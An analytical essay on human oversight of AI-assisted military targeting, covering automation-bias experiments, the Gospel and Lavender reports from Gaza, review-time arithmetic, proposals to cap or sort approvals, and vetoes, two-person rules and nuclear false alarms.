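Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 overall and by 0.27 in tasks that required choosing between fixed options.

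People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI recognized 73 percent of fake hotel reviews, people 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. With pictures of birds, the AI scored 73 percent, people 81 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the machine.

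These experiments do not justify removing the reviewer from strike decisions once the software outperforms her, because they score both kinds of mistake equally. A reviewer who can only stop strikes may block some valid ones, but she cannot add a wrong target. If a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a missed one, the reviewer and software together could still be a better choice than the software alone, even if they are less accurate. The result is, however, a reason not to choose reviewers who know less about the target than the software does.

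### Soldiers who trusted the analyst more

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, found that soldiers trusted AI less than human intelligence officers, whereas most of the literature on military AI assumes that approvers will trust it too much. The researchers built a close replica of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from the officers than when it came from the software, especially when the strike would do much collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference.

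This tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust is called algorithm aversion. No other experiment described here tested as many military personnel or came as close to real targeting, though Shereshevsky warns that it is a single study with clear limitations. The study measures whether soldiers prefer one source to the other, but a soldier could trust software less than an analyst and still approve far too many bad recommendations from both. Testing for that would require including wrong recommendations and counting how many the soldiers caught.

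The West Point study also reports aversion, but its figures look doubtful. It gives rejection rates for correct advice of 44.4 percent among cadets and 45.1 percent among the public, supposedly counting only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. The number of trials doesn't seem to fit that restriction. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and an algorithm in 44 percent of rounds, there would be about 519 trials with an algorithm, whether or not it agreed with the cadet. The paper counts 516. It seems to have included trials in which the algorithm agreed with a correct cadet, who then had no reason to switch. If so, it counted many agreements as rejections.

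The doctors provide better evidence of aversion, since they took correct advice only 34 percent of the time when no citation supported it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often denied that a robot adviser could have moral understanding, and none mentioned following it blindly. But these are participants' own written accounts, and people may not notice how much advice affects them.

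The studies may conflict because the tasks differ. Holbrook's participants had to recall a symbol they had seen for less than a second, and they were unsure of themselves. The Israeli soldiers were judging whether a strike was worth the civilian harm, and people have their own views on that question. If this explains the difference, an analyst who confirms labels all day is more likely to defer than the commander who approves the strike. The commander's caution would then not catch a wrong label, because she would worry about the apartments next to the shed but assume that the shed held missiles.

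### What volunteers at a screen cannot show

Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble how armed forces identify threats. The participants were untrained and could rely only on memory. An analyst can ask for another image, call a colleague or look up the address, and for her automation bias means skipping these checks. The experiment gave participants no further evidence to look for, so it couldn't measure whether people skip such checks.

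These experiments also involved no real deaths, and it is hard to say which way that distorts the results. Real deaths might make people more careful, or so anxious that they welcome a machine's answer. An officer who disagrees with a machine may also have to explain why to a superior, whereas the volunteers lost nothing by disagreeing with a robot. Time pressure could increase deference too, though *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that findings on this are mixed.

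The machines in the experiments were also wrong unusually often. Holbrook's robot was right only by chance, and Dratsch's program was wrong in 30 percent of the later cases. Fielded software may be right for weeks on end, which could increase deference. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found more automation bias with constantly accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has confirmed 2,000 correct labels has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, and could miss the error if it is not.

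The military experiments have hardly measured errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. The West Point experiment could not detect them because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. But these errors matter more in the shed example, where the card does not warn that a fishing cooperative has moved in.

### Patriot crews in 2003

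During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn blame the accidents in part on failures in the system's automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy ones. They write that an error in an automated aid set off a series of human and machine failures, and that established practice favoured the automated settings.

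The case shows that trained crews can let a machine's mistake through when lives depend on it. It is weaker evidence of automation bias in the strict sense, because a crew taught to rely on the automatic settings is following its training when it does so. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that when procedures tell personnel to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote those procedures. Telling such a crew to be more sceptical would put the burden on the wrong people. Two accidents also can't establish how often crews deferred wrongly, because there is no comparable record of the times they correctly overruled the machine.

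Distrusting a machine can also cause deaths. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A general instruction to trust machines less might have protected the Tornado but would not have prevented this shootdown.

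### Kabul in 2021, without a machine's recommendation

People also kill the wrong target without help from software. On 29 August 2021, American forces followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours, mistook its driver, an aid worker, for an Islamic State bomber, and killed him and nine other civilians. There is no official account of a machine recommending the car. The forces were looking for a white Toyota and expected an attack, so each stop the driver made looked like part of a plot. The Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication.

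In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Because every report agreed, he authorized them to fire. They shot at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he still opposes letting a machine make the decision.

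Any estimate of the harm from automation bias should start from how often human staffs make mistakes. Time to watch was not enough for the Kabul analysts, who had hours of video. They also needed someone whose task was to explain the footage as an ordinary working day. Software could help with that, but only if the people who configured it asked for the innocent explanation as well as the hostile one.

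### Deciding before seeing the output

If the label sways the analyst, a headquarters could hide it until she has given her own answer. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that it reduces over-reliance. Holbrook and colleagues similarly recommend a period of deliberation before the advice arrives. They cite an experiment that tested forcing functions on people planning healthy meals.

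Holbrook's participants answered first and rated their confidence, but still changed more than half of their answers when the robot disagreed. A randomized trial by Everett and colleagues, summarized in *AI Consilium* (2026), found that AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Having people answer before they see the AI's recommendation seems, on its own, to make less difference than one might hope.

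The analyst's first answer is more useful if the analyst can't change it. The software could store the analyst's answer, "truck", before it reveals the machine's label, "transporter", and then send the disagreement to a second analyst with a different image. In the earlier example, 26 vehicles in 100 would need this second review. That is a lot of extra work, but the force could limit it to vehicles whose label would support a strike. A commander with several hundred cards could not record her own answer first, because she has no opinion about a shed until she reads its card.

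### Reasons and explanations

A headquarters could also require the reviewer to write down why she agrees. Neither Holbrook's participants nor the cadets had to do this, so their results don't show whether it works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes only that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, among other things. A written reason would probably help if it had to cite something other than the software's output, such as "the vehicles have no launch rails". Without that condition, reviewers will soon be copying out the same sentence, or a language model could write the reason for them.

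Explanations from the machine have a poor record. Vaccaro and colleagues found that they made no significant difference on average. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues (also summarized in *AI Consilium*), biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that showing physicians a model's chain of reasoning did not protect them from its biased answers either, although the estimates are extremely imprecise. Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026) write in *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* that interventions against over-reliance have had mixed results, and that some seem to make it worse by suggesting that the AI fits the task better than it does.

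The Israeli study is more encouraging, since explanations reduced soldiers' aversion to the software and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluation. But making soldiers more willing to accept its recommendations helps only when they are right.

Explanations seem to help when the user can check them. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when verifying the answer was easier than doing the task alone. In the case of the shed, "the vehicle's shape matches a transporter with 90 percent confidence" gives the analyst nothing to verify. An explanation such as "the database entry is six years old, and here is last week's image beside the one from that year" would take her a minute to check and might lead her to the ice.

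### False targets in the queue

Seeding means slipping known mistakes into a reviewer's work to see whether she catches them. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. The argument for seeding in targeting rests on Lyell and Coiera's finding. If people grow careless with a machine that is always right, a few deliberate errors might keep them alert. This is an inference that a force should test in exercises before relying on it.

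Seeding the queue with cards known to be false would at least measure how often analysts miss them. If an analyst sees 300 cards a day and 5 percent are seeded false cards, she gets 15 a day and 60 in four days, which is enough to estimate a miss rate of 20 percent to within about 10 points either way. The queue also needs cards known to be correct, because an analyst who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

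Someone could strike a false target that was planted as a test, so the system must remove every seed before it can become an order, and a fault in that step could be fatal. In live operations it would be safer to seed only the labelling of images, several steps before any weapon is used, and to keep complete false targets for exercises. Some seeds should also be outdated records, since planted coordinate errors don't test whether people catch those.

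In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Michael Santoro proposes that operators watch the system as a whole for strange outputs or drifting patterns of engagement instead of second-guessing single decisions. This would catch a model that suddenly labels every refrigerated truck a transporter, but not one shed wrongly identified as a target among hundreds of correct ones. Monitoring a reliable machine is also the kind of work in which people become complacent.

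### Training and feedback

The cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public. This may reflect their military education, but Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have proved it. Nobody assigned people to West Point at random, and the two surveys were three years apart. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77 percent correct in practice against the public's 52 percent. They still followed wrong advice less often after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. But neither AI background nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice, so it is unclear which part of the cadets' training, if any, made them less likely to follow it, and a short course on how neural networks function may not be enough.

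Experience helped the radiologists but did not fully protect them from the machine's errors. They and the drone players had no way to learn when the machine was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's analysis to see whether participants found out how their decisions had turned out. Explanations were associated with better results when participants also received this feedback, and with worse results when they did not. Because the comparison is between different studies, other differences between them could explain part of the result.

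Targeting staff seldom get such feedback. An analyst who confirms a label may never hear what was in the building, and a collapsed roof looks the same whether the building held missiles or fish. Training could provide this feedback. Instructors could take old targets whose contents investigators later established, show trainees the card as it looked on the day, and tell them the answer after each decision. They should include both cases where the software was wrong and cases where people overruled it when it was right, so that trainees learn to tell the two apart rather than just becoming more suspicious.

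## How much time and how many targets: the limits of review

Blind first answers, second images and written reasons all take time, and a headquarters has only so much of it in a day. The number of targets its staff can review is easy to work out:

targets reviewed per day = reviewers × hours worked × 60 ÷ minutes per target

Reviewing 1,000 targets at 30 minutes each takes 500 reviewer-hours, or 42 people working one 12-hour shift each. A headquarters with 20 reviewers has 240 reviewer-hours per shift, enough for 480 targets. If those 20 people have to review all 1,000 in one shift, they can spend about 14 minutes on each.

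The number of targets per day is rising. The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* quotes a European general as saying that "we are moving from ten targets a day to 300", with hopes of reaching 3,000. According to the journalist Katrina Manson, cited by GZERO Media (2026), the Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and can now process 5,000.

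| Targets a day | Reviewer-hours at 30 minutes each | Time per target with 20 reviewers | Time per target for one commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 150 | 48 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| 1,000 | 500 | 14 minutes | 43 seconds |
| 3,000 | 1,500 | 5 minutes | 14 seconds |
| 5,000 | 2,500 | 3 minutes | 9 seconds |

If one commander has to approve every strike, the last column shows the limit, and hiring analysts does not give her more time. She can rely on their work, but at 14 seconds per target she can't even find out which cases they were unsure about.

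Software also speeds up approvals. The Conversation cites Manson's reporting for Bloomberg that an operator can sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. Two minutes was already too short to investigate a building, so any real review must have happened before the sign-off.

### Why 1,000 strikes in a day do not mean 86 seconds each

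An essay in War on the Rocks calculates that the thousand strikes on the first day in Iran left "roughly eighty-six seconds per targeting decision", which is the 86,400 seconds in a day divided by a thousand. The calculation assumes that a single reviewer handled the targets one after another, and that all the reviewing took place on the day of the strikes. Twenty reviewers working in parallel around the clock would have had almost 29 minutes per target.

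Much of the work was also done in advance. Central Command picks its targets from the existing database described earlier, and its strike orders are typically for two days ahead, according to The Economist. Israeli planners brought a "target bank" of thousands of Iranian sites, with munitions already chosen for each. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, from the British defence institute RUSI, says the pace of the first day was possible only because the two countries had collected data for decades.

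According to officials in Bloomberg's investigation of the Minab school strike, staff had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets in a matter of days, when similar work had once taken weeks or months. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes the passage. If the work took four days, 20 reviewers on 12-hour shifts would have had 58 minutes per target, and a single commander reviewing every target would have had just under three. The Pentagon has not published how many days or reviewers there were, so the 1,000 strikes alone don't show whether the review was careful.

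Checking targets in advance is useful only while the facts stay the same. An Israeli analyst told The Economist that when strikes in Gaza killed civilians, the staff went back to check their information. They often found that Hamas had used the building but had since moved out, and families had moved in. The army rechecked its bank of targets, but not often enough.

Rechecking fixed targets takes few people if a force does it steadily. With 5,000 targets and 15 minutes for each, one round takes 1,250 hours. Spread over 90 days, that is about 14 hours of work a day, which two people can do. If the force leaves it until the last week before a war, it needs 15 people on 12-hour shifts, when everyone else wants them too.

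### Gospel and Lavender

The best-known reports of reviews lasting seconds come from Gaza, where the Israeli army used several programs to find targets after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and facilities to bomb. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) describes it as the last in a series of programs, after others that collect and classify intelligence. According to The Conversation, a former intelligence officer told *+972 Magazine* that it had become "a mass assassination factory".

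Lavender proposes people as targets. Abraham (2024) revealed the program in *+972*. It reportedly gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants (summarized in Fortune, 2024). The data used to identify those characteristics included some civil defence workers. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list of them held as many as 37,000 names. A third program, Where's Daddy?, tracked people on the list and alerted the army when they came home, often to their families.

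Early in the war, the army reportedly gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. Officers did not have to check why the program had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence, according to the passage of the investigation that Longreads (2024) reproduces. The 20-second checks mentioned earlier took place under this approval, and in them an officer mainly made sure that the target was male.

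The army had approved this wide use after checking a random sample and finding the program 90 percent accurate, according to Ynetnews. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on the list by mistake. Checking that a target was male would have caught only the women among them. The 90 percent figure also depends on how the checkers defined a militant. If they used a loose definition, the true share of errors was higher.

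All of this comes from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said they had been directly involved. Fortune wrote that it could not verify their account. Most later articles repeat what the same six people said, so there is less confirmation than the amount of coverage suggests. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the army opens its systems to them.

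The army rejects the account. In a statement The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives it may attack. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions, and that commanders assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm case by case. It also "outright" rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

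Some of the army's account is compatible with what the officers said, because the army described its directives and the officers described their practice. A hurried unit can turn an "independent examination" into a 20-second look. But the two accounts contradict each other about the software, because a score for how closely someone resembles a militant is a prediction that he is one. The army could settle how long the reviews took by releasing logs that show when officers opened and approved each record.

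### Time available and time used

The 86 seconds in Iran was an estimate of the time available per target, whereas the 20 seconds in Gaza was one officer's report of the time he used. Time available and time used can be very different. Reviewing 37,000 names would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and 18,500 hours at 30 minutes each. Fifty reviewers working ten hours a day would finish the longer review in 37 days.

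The army probably had enough people to do this. Israel attacked roughly 25,000 targets in the first two months, more than four times as many as in previous Gaza wars, according to an expert quoted by Responsible Statecraft. That is about 410 a day, and 21 people working ten hours a day could have given each one half an hour. They could usually have taken the time to establish properly whether a man was a fighter, though they could not have known weeks ahead whether his children would be at home on a particular night.

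So if the officers' account is accurate, lack of time does not explain why the checks were so short. The officers gave other reasons: they had no duty to look further, most of the people on the list were of little importance, and superiors wanted more names. "They were always pressuring us, to provide more targets," one told *+972*, as Ynetnews reports. A reviewer in a hurry is also more likely to accept the machine's recommendation, for the reasons given in the previous section.

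This makes staffing a poor measure of review. If an army doubles the number of reviewers, it doubles the time available for review, but the reviewers may still approve targets in 20 seconds. A headquarters therefore has to record how long its reviewers take and which sources they open. Even that is imperfect, because a source can be open on a screen without anyone reading it.

More time also helps only if the reviewer has reliable information. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. A reviewer who spends half an hour on the same faulty data might only become more confident.

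### The argument from speed

Some officers think that human review is the problem. In *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book published under the name "Brigadier General Y.S.", the author complained of a "human bottleneck" in both finding targets and approving them. Abraham identified him as the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit. The general argument runs like this:

1. The side that finds and strikes targets faster wins.
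2. Rivals will speed up their targeting whatever we do.
3. Human review costs time that we would need to keep up.
4. So human review must shrink, or at least become optional.

Britain and its NATO allies argued about the limits of human review in 2026. The British government plans to spend £1.8 billion over four years on a Digital Targeting Web, a network linking sensors, decision-makers and weapons. The aim is to "strike faster and with greater effect" than adversaries, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan*. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* quotes planners who want to act "at a pace that overwhelms adversaries" by 2030.

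A British policy from 2022 requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Some officials want to make that involvement optional, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. Al Carns, then the armed forces minister, told the newspaper that there must always be a human in the loop, but that Britain must be able to take the human out "when required" because its adversaries "won't care". He insisted that this was consistent with existing policy. If he is right, the policy already allows attacks without a human in the loop. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that other NATO members are also debating whether to relax their constraints.

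The UK Ministry of Defence had already opened a review of its rules on autonomous systems that February, citing the need for regulation "as permissive and simple as possible" (*Review of MOD legislation governing autonomous systems*, 2026). But Luke Pollard, another defence minister, has told Parliament that human responsibility must remain and that Britain supports UN work on a new instrument on autonomous weapons, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*.

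### Does faster targeting win?

Speed often helps. A missile launcher may drive away in ten minutes, before a commander who needs eleven can strike it. But most of the delay may come from preparing the target, not from reviewing it. A former NATO general told The Economist that software can reduce tens of hours of work by dozens of people to two minutes. Suppose that preparing a target used to take ten hours, followed by a 30-minute review. With the software, the total falls from 630 minutes to 32. Dropping the review would cut it to two, so the force gets 95 percent of the possible saving while keeping the review.

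The remaining 30 minutes are decisive for the launcher and nearly irrelevant for a warehouse. This delay need not reduce the number of targets a force can strike in a day, because 100 reviewers can review 100 targets at the same time. A general who complains that review is too slow may have too few reviewers.

Striking more targets also doesn't necessarily bring an army closer to winning. In earlier Gaza campaigns, Israel would run out of known fighters and other military objectives. This time, with AI producing more names, the army moved on to more junior operatives, Responsible Statecraft reports, and each additional strike achieved less. The War on the Rocks essay gives an example of a lawful strike on a correctly identified enemy commander that could still do more harm than good. The commander is about to disappear, but he is also in secret talks with a faction exploring a ceasefire,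 and killing him would almost certainly end those talks. A faster system would give the person deciding less time to find out about them.

### Will rivals wait?

In July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented case of its kind in that war (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026, *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*). Ukraine has its own autonomous drone, the Saker Scout, which looks for infantry and 47 categories of military equipment, according to the Financial Times.

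These cases show that armies use such weapons, but not that removing people from the decision gives them an advantage. The Russian drone killed civilians. In May two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia instead. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. One theory in the Latvian military is that the drones locked on to the wrong facility by themselves, possibly because of jamming.

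Jamming is also a different reason for autonomy than the speed of review. According to Semafor, drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when jamming prevents direct control, so nobody can approve their strikes. An officer in Florida reviewing a list of targets for the day after tomorrow does not have this problem. Carns may be right about a drone that has lost its link, but his point doesn't support shorter reviews at headquarters.

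A faster enemy shortens the time for review only when he shortens the time in which a strike would be useful. If he learns to fire a missile five minutes after parking the launcher, instead of 30, the defenders have to find and hit launchers sooner, but they have as long as before to review a strike on his barracks, because the barracks don't move.

### Must human review shrink?

Even if speed wins and rivals won't wait, a force could avoid cutting review by hiring more reviewers, doing more of the work before a war or helping reviewers work faster. The War on the Rocks essay accepts much of the competitive argument but concludes that governments should redesign oversight rather than abandon it. It suggests using AI as a permanent opponent, or "red team", that tests every recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria.

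A software red team could help if it looked for evidence that the targeting software had not used. The essay concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. If the red team objected to one in five of 3,000 daily recommendations, and each objection took ten minutes to review, it would create 100 hours of work a day.

The argument is sound for incoming missiles. According to The Economist, humans in both the American and Israeli forces approve each target except in extreme circumstances such as these. But some insiders told the magazine that the growing number of strikes creates an incentive to let computers fire on targets they have generated themselves. That would turn the exception for air defence into a general rule, even though most targets are not incoming weapons.

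### Four ways to make review fit

Suppose software recommends 3,000 strikes a day, and 40 reviewers each work a 12-hour shift, for a total of 480 hours. If each review takes 30 minutes, they can review 960 of the recommendations.

| Response | What happens to the 3,000 | What the force gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Cap the number | Staff review 960; the rest wait or lapse | Some valid targets, and some surprise |
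| Add reviewers | 125 people review all of them | 85 more skilled people |
| Sort by stakes | 300 get 90 minutes each; 2,700 get 40 seconds | Any real check on the 2,700 |
| Review classes in advance | A commander approves categories, and software or junior staff match targets to them | A person's judgment about each target |

A cap on approvals protects the time for each review. It also exposes a shortage of reviewers, because a general who wants more strikes has to ask for more of them. The cap should limit how many targets each reviewer approves in an hour, not how many strikes the force carries out in a day. A daily limit on strikes would hold back a headquarters that had prepared its targets carefully months before. Reviewers also need a minimum list of things to check, because without one they could still approve each target in 20 seconds until they reached the cap.

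A cap's weakness is that something has to choose the 960 targets. If the software's ranking chooses them, a tighter cap gives that ranking more influence. An enemy who knows about the cap could also fill the queue with decoys. The commander should therefore be able to move an urgent target forward in place of another.

**Adding reviewers** uses some of the manpower that the software saved. A retired colonel who led Maven's development at an army corps said that, according to one classified study, staff could plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the people. Next to that saving, 85 more people seem a small addition, but they have to be skilled, and RUSI lists shortages of digital skills among the obstacles to Britain's targeting network. More analysts also don't reduce the commander's workload. If a commander is to spend five minutes on each of the 3,000 strikes, the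 force needs 21 commanders, each working a 12-hour shift, and most of them will be more junior than the one they replace.

**Sorting by stakes** uses reviewers' time best if the sorting is right. But a home that the database lists as an empty warehouse will land among the 2,700, where nobody has time to notice the error. The force also has to sort by the harm a mistake would do. Lavender's reviewers reportedly spent only seconds on each person, partly because most were unimportant, but a strike on a less important target requires more certainty. By the earlier formula, if an approver has to be 90 percent sure before a strike on a senior fighter, she has to be more than 97 percent sure for a junior one whose death brings a quarter of the benefit. A list that was right nine times in ten would fall well short of that standard.

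**Reviewing classes in advance** appeals to David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ. In 2014 he chaired a commission that doubted whether autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war, but he has since changed his mind. He told *The Guardian*, according to a summary by the Bulgarian news site Vesti, that people will inevitably have to supervise such systems and design their moral rules, without authorizing each engagement.

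Approving a class of targets in advance works when its members are alike and easy to recognize. A captain can decide in the morning that her ship will shoot down any missile coming straight at it, and lose little by deciding early. Advance approval works badly for "buildings used by the Revolutionary Guard", because the hard question is whether a particular building belongs in the class. The reported blanket approval of Lavender's lists in effect approved a class, "men whom Lavender marks", in which membership depended on the program's output.

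A headquarters can combine these methods by approving classes for incoming missiles, rechecking fixed targets in peacetime and capping the rest. A cap that is too low will sometimes let a launcher escape, and people may die as a result, so the commander needs the power to raise it by bringing in more reviewers. But when the queue is full of buildings, a low cap usually means only that some of them are not struck that day.

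## The power to refuse: vetoes, two-person rules and nuclear launch

A cap on approvals gives a commander time to say no, but the time is worth little if the strike can go ahead without her. A veto is a power to refuse that meets four conditions:

1. The holder may refuse because she thinks the action is wrong, without having to find a fault in the paperwork.
2. She learns of the action early enough to refuse.
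3. Nobody punishes her for refusing in good faith.
4. The action then stops, and nobody can revive it by asking someone else.

Many apparent vetoes fail the last condition. If the lawyer in the shed case refuses to clear the strike but the commander can ask the lawyer at the next desk, the refusal only delays the commander by ten minutes. Organizations also grant several weaker powers that are easy to confuse with a veto.

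| Power | What the holder can do | What her "no" does |
|---|---|---|
| Right to object | Put her disagreement on record | Nothing, unless it persuades someone |
| Right to be consulted | Be heard before the decision | Nothing, unless it persuades the person who decides |
| Duty to verify an order | Check that the order is genuine and complete | Stops a forged or garbled order, but not a genuine one |
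| Veto | Refuse on the merits | Stops the action |

The intelligence officer who telephoned colleagues about the Belgrade target in 1999 could object, and the bomber flew anyway.

A veto also depends on whether silence counts as refusal or consent. A strike that needs the commander's signature can't happen while she is asleep, but if it goes ahead unless she objects within two minutes, she has to be awake, informed and quick to stop it.

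### Two officers, two keys

The two-person rule requires two authorized people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or its launch controls. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a launch centre for American Minuteman missiles, two officers have to turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Either officer can therefore stop their own crew from launching.

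She can't stop the launch, however. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who became a leading critic of American launch procedure, explained why. Five crews control a squadron of 50 missiles, and any two crews can fire all of them, so three crews can refuse without effect. (A single crew's vote starts a timer, and another crew can cancel it before the time runs out.)

Suppose a reckless but genuine order arrives, and each of the ten officers independently has a 20 percent chance of refusing. A two-officer crew refuses if either officer does, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The missiles stay in their silos only if at least four of the five crews refuse, which has a probability of 5 × 0.36⁴ × 0.64 + 0.36⁵, or about 6 percent. Changing only the voting rule, so that any one officer could stop the launch, would raise that probability to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent.

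Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never otherwise, a problem the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the always/never dilemma. Under the Minuteman rule, an officer who wants to start a war on his own needs the codes and three accomplices, with the four of them split between two launch centres. But a launch can still go ahead if an enemy destroys three of the launch centres, or if three crews refuse to turn their keys.

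### What the codes prove

The president identifies himself to officers at the Pentagon's command centre with a code on a card he carries. The officers then send the launch crews an encrypted message about as long as a tweet, and the crews check its codes against sealed ones in their safe. The message also contains the code that unlocks the missiles. Blair estimates that missiles in silos can launch about five minutes after the president's order, and those on submarines about ten minutes after that.

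These steps establish that the order came from the president. Nobody tells the crews why he gave it, or whether anyone advised against it. Like the reviewers who found that the Belgrade coordinates matched the database, the crews confirm that two entries agree. They perform this duty well, but it gives them no say in whether the launch is a good idea.

### Why nobody can overrule the president

A president would normally confer with the defense secretary and senior officers before ordering a launch, if there was time, but he doesn't need anyone's agreement. This sole authority began as a restraint on the armed forces. After the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his express permission, which gave him a veto over his generals.

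Some officials have tried to improvise a check on the president's power to launch nuclear weapons. In August 1974, as Richard Nixon's presidency was ending, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check any unusual order from the White House with him, though he had no legal power to block one. In January 2021, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reminded officers at the command centre that the launch procedure included him. He later told Congress that he was in the chain of communication, not the chain of command. The procedure calls for the president to consult the chairman, but the president can skip that step.

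Officers must refuse an order that is clearly illegal, and defenders of the system often cite this duty as the safeguard. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded the nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in 2017 that officers could refuse an illegal launch order. When a senator asked what would happen next, Kehler said he didn't know exactly. General John Hyten, who then held that command, said a few days later that he would tell the president the order was illegal and the president would then ask what would be legal.

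This duty is weaker than a veto. It applies only to illegal orders, and a lawful order can still be disastrous. Lawyers review the standard strike options long in advance, so an officer with a few minutes to decide will find it hard to call one clearly illegal. The president can also dismiss an officer who refuses and give the order to that officer's deputy. Even asking about the problem can end a career. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

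Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman of Columbia University proposed in 2018 that the defense secretary be required to certify that a launch order is valid, and the attorney general that it is legal, unless the United States is already under nuclear attack. The usual objection to requiring another official's approval is that an enemy could prevent a launch by killing or cutting off that official. This is a serious problem when missiles are on their way, but much less serious when the president wants to strike first, because he can then usually wait.

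Two objections apply even to first use. Allies who rely on an American threat to use nuclear weapons first might find that threat less credible if two more officials had to agree. A president who appoints the officials can also dismiss them until he finds one who signs. The signature would therefore meet the fourth condition only if dismissing an official also delayed the launch.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

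On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air-defence headquarters in Colorado and at the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not on board. Within minutes, officers learned from the satellite and radar stations that none of them had detected a launch. Data from a simulated attack had entered the live warning system.

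The following June, the screens showed two incoming missiles, then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. The numbers kept changing and differed between command posts, which made officers suspicious. The sensors had again detected nothing. A faulty 46-cent chip was putting twos in messages where zeros belonged, and it did so again three days later.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one missile launched from the United States, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the warning centre, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that he distrusted the new system, that ground radar showed nothing, and that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected off high clouds as missile exhaust.

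Petrov had no veto. His job was to report, and his superiors could have acted against his advice. He was later reprimanded, officially for failing to keep his log during the alarm. He knew that a real first strike would have been much larger, which the software had no way to take into account. In the two American cases, officers doubted the screens, but they could resolve their doubts only because the satellites and radars reported separately.

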